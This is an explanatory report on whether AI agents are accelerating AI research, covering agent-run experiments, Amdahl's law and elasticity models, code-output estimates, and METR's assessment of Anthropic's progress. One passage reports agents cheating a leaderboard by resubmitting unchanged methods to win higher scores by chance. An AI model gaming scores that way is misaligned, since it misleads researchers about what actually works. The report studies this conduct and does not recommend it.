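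The agents also stayed close to what they had read. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which extends a published approach. This looks like crystallized skill combined with a lot of tuning. Chen and colleagues then had some agents submit only methods that an AI judge rated as sufficiently new. In a separate audit of the model's behaviour, the new method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. So the agents could move away from familiar methods when required to, but newer methods were not reliably better.

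The same underlying model therefore failed in one study and succeeded in the other. The studies differed in topic, but also in how much judgement the agents needed. Chen and colleagues had chosen what to measure, which mattered because methods tuned on only one benchmark did not generalize. A leaderboard also makes it easy to drop a bad idea and to see when another is better. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question.

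For some research, nobody has a trustworthy way to score the results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many important tasks in alignment research are hard to supervise. Automated work on them could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. More trials would not expose these errors, because the same kind of mistake would keep passing a flawed test.

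### How many trials make up for weak judgement

Where a good test exists, an agent with poor judgement can simply try more ideas. If each idea works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* trials is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose a good researcher picks ideas that work 1 time in 20. Twenty trials give a 64% chance of at least one success. An agent with weaker judgement, whose ideas work 1 time in 100, needs about 100 trials for the same chance, or about five times as many experiments.

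Whether that is affordable depends on how much compute each trial uses. If a trial takes half an hour on a single chip, as in Chen and colleagues' study, the 80 extra trials take 40 chip-hours, and running them is probably cheaper than paying a researcher to choose better. If a trial takes 1,000 chips for a week, the extra trials take more than 13 million chip-hours, so judgement that avoids them is very valuable.

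Autoresearch, a program released by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has an agent edit the code that trains a small language model, run a short training session and keep the change if the result improves. In March 2026 Karpathy reported leaving it to run for about two days on a model with 12 layers. It found about 20 changes that lowered the model's error on text outside its training set. He then tried them on a model with 24 layers, and all of them still helped. Together they cut the training time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours, or about 11%.

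That is roughly 0.6% per change. Nobody had to judge in advance which edits were promising, because the program could test each one quickly. But Karpathy had chosen the model, the measure of success and the larger test, and the loop improved an existing design in many small steps. The result is good evidence that trials can replace judgement in tuning, but much weaker evidence that they can do so in research where a single trial is expensive or success is hard to define.

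Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. OpenAI noted that use of its coding agent, Codex, and available computing power had both grown at the same time, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If twenty versions of one idea succeed or fail together, they count as a single trial, and the chance of success stays at 5%. The agents working on sycophancy nearly all chose the same approach, and they were lucky that it worked. If it hadn't, a hundred more variations might have failed too, and an agent or a person would have had to recognise that the problem lay with the whole family of methods.

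### When small tests mislead

Laboratories can't try every idea in a full-size training run, so they test ideas on small models first. These tests are sometimes wrong, and the errors matter more when most ideas are bad. Suppose 80% of the ideas that work pass a small test, and 5% of those that don't work pass by chance. The table shows the results for 1,000 ideas.

| | 1 idea in 20 works | 1 idea in 100 works |
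|---|---|---|
| Good ideas that pass | 40 | 8 |
| Useless ideas that pass | about 48 | about 50 |
| Share of passes that are good | 46% | 14% |
| Larger tests needed per good idea | about 2 | about 7 |

With weak judgement, the laboratory needs five times as many small tests per good idea and more than three times as many large ones. The increase in large tests is more serious because they are likely to cost far more. Agents can make matters worse by exploiting randomness in the test scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

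A weak test can also throw good ideas away, as happened to the agents with open questions. If 1 idea in 20 works but the test detects only 30% of the working ideas, it takes about 68 trials to have a 64% chance of finding one, compared with 20 trials with a perfect test. An agent that proposes ideas as well as a good researcher would then do little better than the agent with poor ideas and a perfect test.

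Repeating a small test reduces random error, but it can't reveal a problem that exists only at a larger scale. Suppose the filter for near-identical documents removes 40% of the available text. A small model needs so little text that it never trains on the same document twice, with or without the filter. A large model may need the whole collection, so after filtering it would have to train on many documents more than once. The filter could therefore help every small model in the test and harm the large one.

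Other improvements fade as models grow. For example, a built-in hint about grammar may help a small model, while a large one would learn the same thing from the text. If an improvement loses half its value each time the model's size quadruples, it keeps nearly half its value at 4.7 times the size, the largest jump in Chen and colleagues' main experiments, but only 3% at about 1,000 times the size. Testing at several sizes would reveal this trend, though someone would still have to judge whether it continues beyond the largest test.

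Chen and colleagues also tested the method on a model closer to a commercial release. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. So the method can work on a frontier model, at least for a limited set of known failures and when little training follows. They warn that harder failures may appear only when an agent has been working for days. Finding those could take many long runs, so an automated researcher could try far fewer ideas.

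### Learning judgement from results

Every trial also adds to a record of which ideas worked. Chen and colleagues suggest using such records to train a model that forecasts whether an idea will succeed before anyone tests it, and which measurements that take little compute predict the results of runs that take a lot. If this worked, judgement about familiar kinds of experiment would become another crystallized skill. If the forecasts raised an agent's success rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20, it would need about four-fifths fewer trials for each success.

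AI reviewers could play a similar role. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that reliably recognised good research could supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Their AI reviewers mostly rejected both bad papers, which is encouraging, but the experiment included no good papers, so the reviewers might have rejected almost anything.

Both proposals need many examples whose outcomes are known. Half-hour experiments can supply thousands, but very large training runs are too expensive to repeat often, and an unfamiliar approach has few close precedents at any scale. Human researchers have to learn from the same few cases, but a model would already need a good deal of fluid intelligence to learn as much from them.

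## How faster tasks add up to faster research

Agents now do much of the engineering in AI research, while people still choose most of the ideas and judge the results. If only the engineering gets faster, the rest of the job limits how much research as a whole can speed up. That limit depends on whether researchers can change how they work and on how many chips they have.

### Amdahl's law

The simplest estimate uses a point Gene Amdahl made in the 1960s, that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to a research project. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, 60 of them on coding and running experiments and 40 on everything else. If agents make the coding and running ten times faster, those 60 hours become 6. The project now takes 46 hours, so it is about 2.2 times faster.

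In general, if a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the new time is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of the old one, and the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.6, the limit is 2.5, even if coding and running take no time.

Most of the gain from faster coding therefore comes from the first tenfold speed-up. If agents made the coding a hundred times faster instead of ten, the overall speed-up would rise only from 2.2 to just under 2.5. If the coding stayed ten times faster but the other 40 hours of work went one and a half times faster, it would rise to 3.1. Time spent checking what the agents did reduces the gain. If the researcher needs 10 hours for this, the original project takes 56 hours and the speed-up drops from 2.2 to 1.8.

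A researcher with several agents can read one set of results while an agent codes the next experiment. If her work and the agents' work overlapped perfectly, each project would take only the 40 hours she spends on it herself. That would bring her to the limit of 2.5 but not past it.

The limit rises if AI takes over some of those 40 hours. If the work that only people can do shrinks from 40% to 20% of the total, the limit doubles to 5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in an economic model, where every 1% improvement in AI technology shrinks the human-only share of research tasks by a fixed percentage. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent runaway progress if automation advances quickly enough. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's researchers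 still rated AI below themselves at picking promising directions, so that part of the 40 hours has probably shrunk least.

### When researchers change how they work

Researchers change their mix of work when one task gets faster, but Amdahl's law assumes that the mix stays the same. If coding becomes ten times faster, someone who used to spend a day deciding which of three designs to build may instead build all three and compare them, replacing some thinking with coding.

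Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Let *C* be the amount of coding work and *N* the amount of everything else, each relative to its level before AI, and let β be the share of time that coding used to take. Research output, again relative to its old level, is

*Y* = [β*C*^ρ + (1 − β)*N*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If coding becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, researchers do about σ% more of it relative to other work. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, like left and right shoes, where having more of one helps little without more of the other. When σ is exactly 1, the function simplifies to the Cobb-Douglas form, *Y* = *C*^β × *N*^(1−β).

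If coding becomes *g* times faster and researchers then divide their time in the best possible way, the overall speed-up is

[β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

When σ is 0, this becomes Amdahl's law. The table uses the earlier example, where coding takes 60% of the time and is sped up tenfold, and varies only the elasticity.

| σ | Overall speed-up | Share of time on coding afterwards | Limit, however fast coding becomes |
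|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 13% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 32% | 6.3 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 60% | none |
| 2 | 6.4 | 94% | none |

So the same agents could make research twice as fast or six times as fast. The right elasticity probably differs between kinds of research. In Karpathy's tuning loop, running trials replaced nearly all the judgement about which edits to try, so the elasticity (σ) was high. When Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on open questions, hundreds of extra experiments did not make up for abandoning an idea too soon. An average elasticity for a whole laboratory hides this difference, and that average could fall over time as the laboratory finishes the work in which trials can replace judgement well.

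### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa used the CES function to work out what this implies about *uplift*, how many times as much a person or team produces with AI as without it. As he defines it, an uplift of 3 means AI is as useful as making every researcher three times as fast at everything.

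Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has not sped up anything else. An eightfold rise in code can come from writing more code per hour, spending more hours on it, or both. For each elasticity, he works out which combination fits.

| σ | Code per hour of coding | Share of time now on coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times as much | 3.5% | 2.56 |
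| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If the elasticity is low, coding must have become enormously faster. Researchers now spend most of their time on the other work that limits them, and the gain comes from the hours freed from coding. If the elasticity is high, coding has sped up much less, and researchers spend nearly all day on it because extra code can substitute for other work. If coding had become 23 times faster and extra code were still highly valuable, people would have produced far more than eight times as much. The size of the speedup and the value of extra code offset each other, so the uplift stays close to 2.8. Kwa admits this is partly luck, since the offset is nearly exact only when output has risen about 7.4 times.

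The figures are also evidence against the strict form of Amdahl's law. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half the time, then even instant coding could only double the number of projects and the amount of code, so code output could not have risen eightfold. Kwa thinks it unlikely that coding is more than 23 times faster or that Anthropic's staff now spend less than 17% of their time on it. If neither is true, σ is at least 0.5. This inference holds only if the extra code is useful, because people can write any amount of useless code whatever the value of σ.

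The elasticity has little effect on the uplift so far but a large effect on future gains. If σ is 0.5 and coding doubles in speed again, the uplift rises only from about 2.75 to 3.0, and it can never exceed 4. If σ is 2, the same doubling raises it from 2.9 to about 5.3. Records of how researchers spend their time could show which case is closer to the truth, because coding would take 17% of the day if σ is 0.5 and 83% if σ is 2.

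Kwa's estimate is much more sensitive to the assumption that coding used to take half of researchers' time, which is roughly the median answer when he asks people. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the uplift is 8^β, where β is the share of time that coding used to take. A share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9, and a share of 60% would give 3.5. Kwa notes that a fuller analysis should vary this share.

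Lines of code are also a poor unit, because AI might write more lines to do the same job. In an early-2025 trial by METR, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is about 4.4 times. AI may also help more with low-stakes code than with the code that matters most. Adjusting for that alone lowers Kwa's range to 2.3–2.7, and adjusting for the extra lines as well lowers it to about 1.8–2.1.

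Researchers may also produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand, some of it simply because it is fun. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming all the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. His colleague Nate Rush gives these problems more weight. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, which means an uplift of only 1.6 in the Cobb-Douglas case.

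Kwa responds to the concern about wordiness by noting that Anthropic's output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then 8 times. Newer models do not seem much wordier than their predecessors, so most of the later rise should be real. This reasonably answers the concern about wordiness but not the one about low-value code, since people ask for less valuable code as coding gets faster. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, and he expects help with non-coding work to push it higher. Because the evidence depends so heavily on one company's line count, anything from about 1.5 to 3 seems compatible with it.

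### Chips as the second limit

A researcher who works 2.5 times as fast still has to wait for her experiments to run. They depend on *experiment compute*, the computing power a laboratory spends on testing research ideas rather than on training or serving the final model. If agents prepare ten training runs in a day and the cluster has room for two, the other eight have to wait.

Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research grows as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this rule, an uplift of 2.83 with no extra chips makes research 1.77 times faster, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of about 3.5. This is probably one reason Anthropic's estimate of its own overall acceleration is lower than Kwa's figure for researchers.

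Greenblatt's rule is a Cobb-Douglas function, so the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is fixed at 1. The next table varies the elasticity while keeping his weights and the amount of compute constant. It shows how many times faster research becomes when AI multiplies labour by 2.5, 10 or 100.

| σ between labour and compute | Labour × 2.5 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
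| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 2.58 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 41 |

The elasticity hardly matters at today's uplift unless it is close to zero. But if laboratories had the equivalent of a hundred times their present staff, the elasticity would determine whether research went twice as fast or forty times as fast.

The value of 2.58 comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which Whitfill and Wu tried to infer the elasticity from what laboratories had bought. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A laboratory that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying far more chips per person, while one that can't should keep the ratio about the same. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, before AI did much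 of the research. They estimated σ as the slope from regressing the logarithm of experiment compute per employee on the logarithm of the wage divided by the price of compute. At 2.58, a laboratory whose staff became twice as expensive relative to compute would use about six times as much compute per person.

Their second version of the model replaces the amount of compute with the number of experiments near the size of the latest models. The reasoning is that ideas for large models need large tests, so the demand for compute grows with the models. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace compute at all.

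An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose that over some years wages stay the same, the price of a calculation falls to a tenth of what it was, and the largest training run grows a hundredfold. Over the same period, a laboratory increases its experiment compute per researcher a hundredfold. Measured in calculations, compute per researcher has grown a hundredfold while its price has fallen to a tenth, so σ is 2 and the laboratory appears to substitute compute for researchers readily. Measured in experiments of frontier size, the laboratory runs as many per researcher as before, although each costs ten times as much, so σ is 0 and it appears unable to substitute researchers for experiments.

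The data can't settle which count is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures on experiment compute for most firms and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. The wage data are partly guesswork, and the headcounts include sales and operations staff. The more optimistic result is also fragile. It falls to 0.89, just within the range for complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute in another way. On the other hand, if compute in general were the right input, accounting for the size of the final training run should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed enormously.

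The main reply to the pessimistic version is that more thought can make each experiment more useful. Whitfill and Wu themselves describe how researchers could design experiments more carefully, choose them better, or run them on small models and extrapolate. A laboratory that could extrapolate accurately from runs a thousandth of the full size would get a thousand times as many useful experiments from its chips. Researchers already do much of this, though, so AI would have to extrapolate better than they do now. A constant advantage from extrapolation changes neither the estimated elasticity nor the conditions for runaway progress.

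AI would also have to choose better experiments. Cutting the trials needed for each success to a fifth helps as much as having five times as many chips, but agents with weak judgement need more trials. Research judgement is therefore the best substitute for scarce compute, but it is also the skill that AI has shown least convincingly.

Agents can save some compute by finding a bug before a run is launched or stopping a run that has clearly failed. If a fifth of a laboratory's experiment compute goes to runs that fail for avoidable reasons, preventing all those failures would leave room for 25% more useful experiments, but this would be a one-time gain. More efficient training code also lets the laboratory do more with the same chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that this helps experiments and the final training run equally, so if the laboratory uses the saving to train a larger final model,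 it can run no more experiments near that size than before.

The agents need chips too, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between running agents and running the experiments they propose. At some point it gains more by switching off some agents and using their chips for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how AI capability feeds back into AI research. It treats inference compute, which runs the agents, as a separate input alongside human labour and experiment compute, and a shortage of any of the three weakens the link from more capable models to better algorithms. A shortage of good data could break the next link, from better algorithms to better models.

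### How much of the gain reaches finished software

Software developers have adopted the same tools, and records from several stages of their work show how much of a gain at one stage carries through to the next.

The best-known evidence on single tasks is a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Becker, Rush and colleagues gave 16 developers 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average, and randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. The models were Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which later systems have far surpassed, so the slowdown reveals little about agents in late 2026. The developers' misjudgement is still a reason to be careful with surveys that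 ask people how much time AI saves them.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025. Ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, though both margins of error included zero. By then many developers refused to do half their work without AI, especially as METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore lacked the developers and tasks that AI would help most, and METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound on the speedup.

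Another difficulty was that developers worked on something else while an agent was busy. Suppose a task takes a developer 4 hours by hand. With agents it takes 6 hours from start to finish, but she keeps four tasks going at once, so she finishes about 2.7 times as many per day. A laboratory with forty unrelated ideas to test benefits from this higher output. But when each experiment depends on the last one's result, the work speeds up only if the individual steps take less time, and running more agents side by side doesn't help.

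Time saved on a task can also exceed the value gained. If an agent takes minutes to build a dashboard that would have taken two days, the time saving looks large, but without AI nobody would have built the dashboard. In January 2026, METR analysed coding transcripts from seven of its own staff and found time savings of 1.5 to 13 times. For this reason, it treats those figures as a soft upper limit on true uplift, which it puts substantially lower (METR, 2026). In another study, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more *value* they created with AI. METR reports a median answer of 1.4 to 2 times on its *Featured Research* page, but warns that there are reasons to doubt the size of the gain.

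Records from a whole company avoid some of these problems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their productivity within a year. The study measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues review before merging. By April 2026 the average developer produced 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Much of that increase could have other causes, so the study compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with other developers' output in the same months. Its main estimate is that using AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. The effect began with a jump of about 12% and grew as developers used the tools more.

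By then the firm attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, while its output had risen moderately. Amdahl's law can explain this in more than one way. Developers would produce about 1.46 times as much if coding took 35% of their time and became ten times faster, or if it took 60% of their time and became about twice as fast. As with Anthropic's figures, we cannot tell from output alone which part of the work changed.

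The study does show that work piled up at code review. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The firm coped mostly by handing review to AI. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, and automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo changes more often than before, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. He and colleagues cannot rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

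A research laboratory could also relax its own limit by checking less. The risk is greater in research, because a bug in a product often makes something break, while a wrong experimental result can look normal and mislead later work.

The gains at this firm were also concentrated in newer code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Because the firm was keen on AI and did not cap spending, He and colleagues regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than an average.

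*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the gains from AI coding tools through to finished products. It matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, including agents that work alone, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code, saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes, made 2.5 times as many pull requests and worked on 1.5 times as many projects. They published only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that users install.

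To explain this fading, Demirer and colleagues treat software as a series of stages. Each stage combines the output of the one before with fresh effort, such as review or design decisions, through a CES function. The elasticity that best fits the data is 0.25, so the output of one stage is a poor replacement for effort at the next. If 1% more output from the earlier stage raises the later stage's output by θ%, then even unlimited output from the earlier stage multiplies it by no more than

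(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)).

With θ at 0.6 and σ at 0.25, this limit is only 1.36, compared with 3.4 under the earlier formula. The limits differ because Demirer and colleagues hold human effort at the later stages constant, whereas the earlier formula assumes people can move the hours they save to wherever they are most useful. In practice developers will move some of their time, as Demirer and colleagues accept, but much of the benefit depends on how much they can move. A laboratory whose engineers cannot do the work of its few senior decision-makers is closer to the lower limit.

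The number of releases probably understates the gain, since a release can contain more or better features than before. But users don't seem to have noticed much improvement. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps but no rise in total use during the first three months after launch. Part of the reason would not apply to AI research, because app developers have to find customers, while a laboratory that discovers a better training method only has to be convinced itself that the method works.

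An elasticity of 0.25 is also below Kwa's lower bound of 0.5, though the two numbers measure different things. Kwa's is for coding versus all other research work, while Demirer and colleagues' is for the steps between writing code and releasing it. Still, a seventeenfold rise in lines of code led to only 30% more releases, which makes it easier to believe Rush's suspicion that much of Anthropic's extra code has little value.

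Neither software study includes the cost of experiments, since most developers can test a change in minutes on an ordinary computer. If researchers at an AI laboratory became 1.46 times as productive in all their work, like the developers in He and colleagues' main estimate, Greenblatt's weights imply that research would be about 1.2 times as fast with the same chips. With Kwa's uplift of 2.5, it would be about 1.7 times as fast.

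## Whether progress inside a leading laboratory has sped up

Kwa estimates the speed of research starting from lines of code. A more direct approach is to check whether a laboratory's models are improving faster than they used to. METR did this at Anthropic and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI.

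### What METR could see

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). According to METR's list of the data, reproduced in the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for internal models, figures on the computing power used in training, and historical records of how efficient its methods had become. METR also saw headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code and pull requests, spending on agents, and internal documents about autonomous research by AI. It held about 15 interviews with key staff on a wide range of topics, excluding particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

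Two Anthropic researchers met with METR frequently, collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. An outsider would struggle to interpret such records without this kind of help, but the help also gave Anthropic some influence over how METR understood them. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though the companies it evaluates give it access to models and the tokens to run them.

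The most valuable data were probably the scores of models that Anthropic had not released. Without them, the record would stop at the latest public release and miss the months in which AI was helping most. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October.

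### A steeper line on the index

METR's main public evidence is a *capabilities index*, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI publishes one, the ECI. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which also includes benchmarks that are not public, as thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, explains. The index relies on item response theory, a statistical method that comes from educational testing. In a simple form, each benchmark has a difficulty *d* and a steepness *a*, each model has an ability θ, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is

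1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *d*))).

This is the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. An old model tested only on easy tasks can then be compared on the same scale with a new one tested only on hard tasks, as long as some models in between were tested on both.

Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means the company made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out. Almost every version still gave a ratio of around two, according to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez.

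The ratio doesn't depend on the units of the index. If Anthropic multiplied every score by ten, the old and new slopes would both become ten times steeper. But if a point near the top of the scale stands for less real improvement than a point near the bottom, a steady rise in ability will look like acceleration. Trying different benchmarks is a partial check on this, but nobody has an independent measure of ability to compare the scale with.

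The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the slopes. METR's overall range, which also accounts for its other evidence and its doubts about the index, is wider. METR's best guess is that progress sped up by a factor of about 2, but it would not be surprised by a true value closer to 1.3 or 3. One doubt is that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025. If its normal pace was 25% faster than in those years, the estimated speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.5.

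### Why training compute doesn't explain it

METR is confident that larger training runs did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic uses far more computing power than it did a year ago, but this would explain faster progress only if compute had started to grow *faster*.

Suppose a laboratory quadruples its training compute every year, and each quadrupling adds 5 points to the index. Compute then adds 5 points every year, even though each year's increase takes four times as many chips as the last. To add 10 points a year, compute would have to grow sixteenfold every year. METR had compute figures for many parts of the training process and concluded that no such change in the growth rate caused the acceleration. Its public finding is about training compute, so it doesn't by itself rule out a contribution from faster growth in experiment compute.

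METR explains in its summary (available in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*) that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growing compute. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, something else has to increase a great deal to double the overall rate of progress.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

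METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but it is very uncertain about the number and concludes more cautiously that AI causes "a majority". Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning, but part of it is public.

METR considered other explanations, such as a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough. Any of these could have started the acceleration, but METR doubts they can explain why it has lasted. A single breakthrough improves the models once, and progress then returns to its old rate. This argument works well against single events, but a run of separate human discoveries could also keep the pace high for a year. METR could look for such a run because it had records of which staff were behind which advances, but readers can't see what it found.

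The timing also fits, though only loosely. The line steepens around October 2025, roughly when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. But METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Similarly, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model scored well above the company's earlier trend, but Anthropic interviewed the people involved and credited human research with all the gains it could identify. METR thinks AI's contribution has grown since then. If so, the line has stayed steep first because of human discoveries and then because of AI assistance.

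Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. One researcher described finding very promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. This approach uses many trials in place of judgement, as Karpathy's tuning loop does, except that people still supply the ideas.

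The 80% figure also makes it possible to separate two meanings of *AI research acceleration*. METR's factor of 2 compares the current pace with an earlier one. The launchpad claim needs a comparison with the pace Anthropic would have now if it had no AI help. Let *A* be the acceleration relative to earlier years and *s* the share of the extra speed that AI causes. Without AI the pace would be 1 + (1 − *s*)(*A* − 1), so AI makes progress faster by a factor of

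*A* / [1 + (1 − *s*)(*A* − 1)].

If *A* is 2 and *s* is 80%, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.67 times as fast. The table shows the results for other values in METR's range and for a share of only 50%.

| Pace relative to earlier years | Effect of AI if it causes 50% of the extra speed | Effect of AI if it causes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | 1.17 | 1.30 |
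| 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.14 |

METR's figure of 1.67 is about finished models, which improve partly because training runs grow, while Kwa's estimate from lines of code is about research alone. The two therefore agree less well than they seem to, even though Kwa's uplift of 2.5 would make research about 1.7 times as fast with the same chips. Suppose that models used to gain 10 points a year, 5 from growing compute and 5 from better methods. If they now gain 20 and compute still supplies 5, better methods supply 15. Without AI they would gain 12, including 7 from better methods. In this example, AI has made methods improve about 2.1 times as fast (15 / 7), which requires an uplift of about 4 by Greenblatt's rule of thumb.

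An uplift of 4 is above the range that the evidence on code supports. The calculation assumes that compute and methods contributed equally, and the gap is smaller if methods always contributed more. Anthropic's models have also improved since the second quarter of 2026, when the company produced the code count that Kwa used. Still, METR's central estimate requires AI to help researchers more than the code figures suggest.

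### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

Anthropic's employees believe AI helps them much more than that. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff had reported about half that multiple with Claude Mythos 5.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little effort, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. A researcher might think only of the tasks she gives to Claude and forget the meetings, waiting and decisions that fill the rest of her week. By Greenblatt's rule, a true uplift of 12 would make research almost four times as fast even with no extra chips, which is hard to reconcile with a doubling in the models' progress.

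METR's other work gives more grounds for doubt. In its survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, well above the reported gain in the value of their work. Respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, although METR's randomised trial from early that year (METR 2025) found that AI slowed developers down. Both results could be right, since the two groups were different people doing different work, but recollections are less reliable than measurements.

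Anthropic's earlier figure of a fourfold productivity gain with Mythos met similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rates a true fourfold gain as very unlikely. METR accepts that the polls and interviews together are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but they would also be consistent with a much smaller effect if staff exaggerate.

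### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, while METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. METR's conclusions do depend on redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data.

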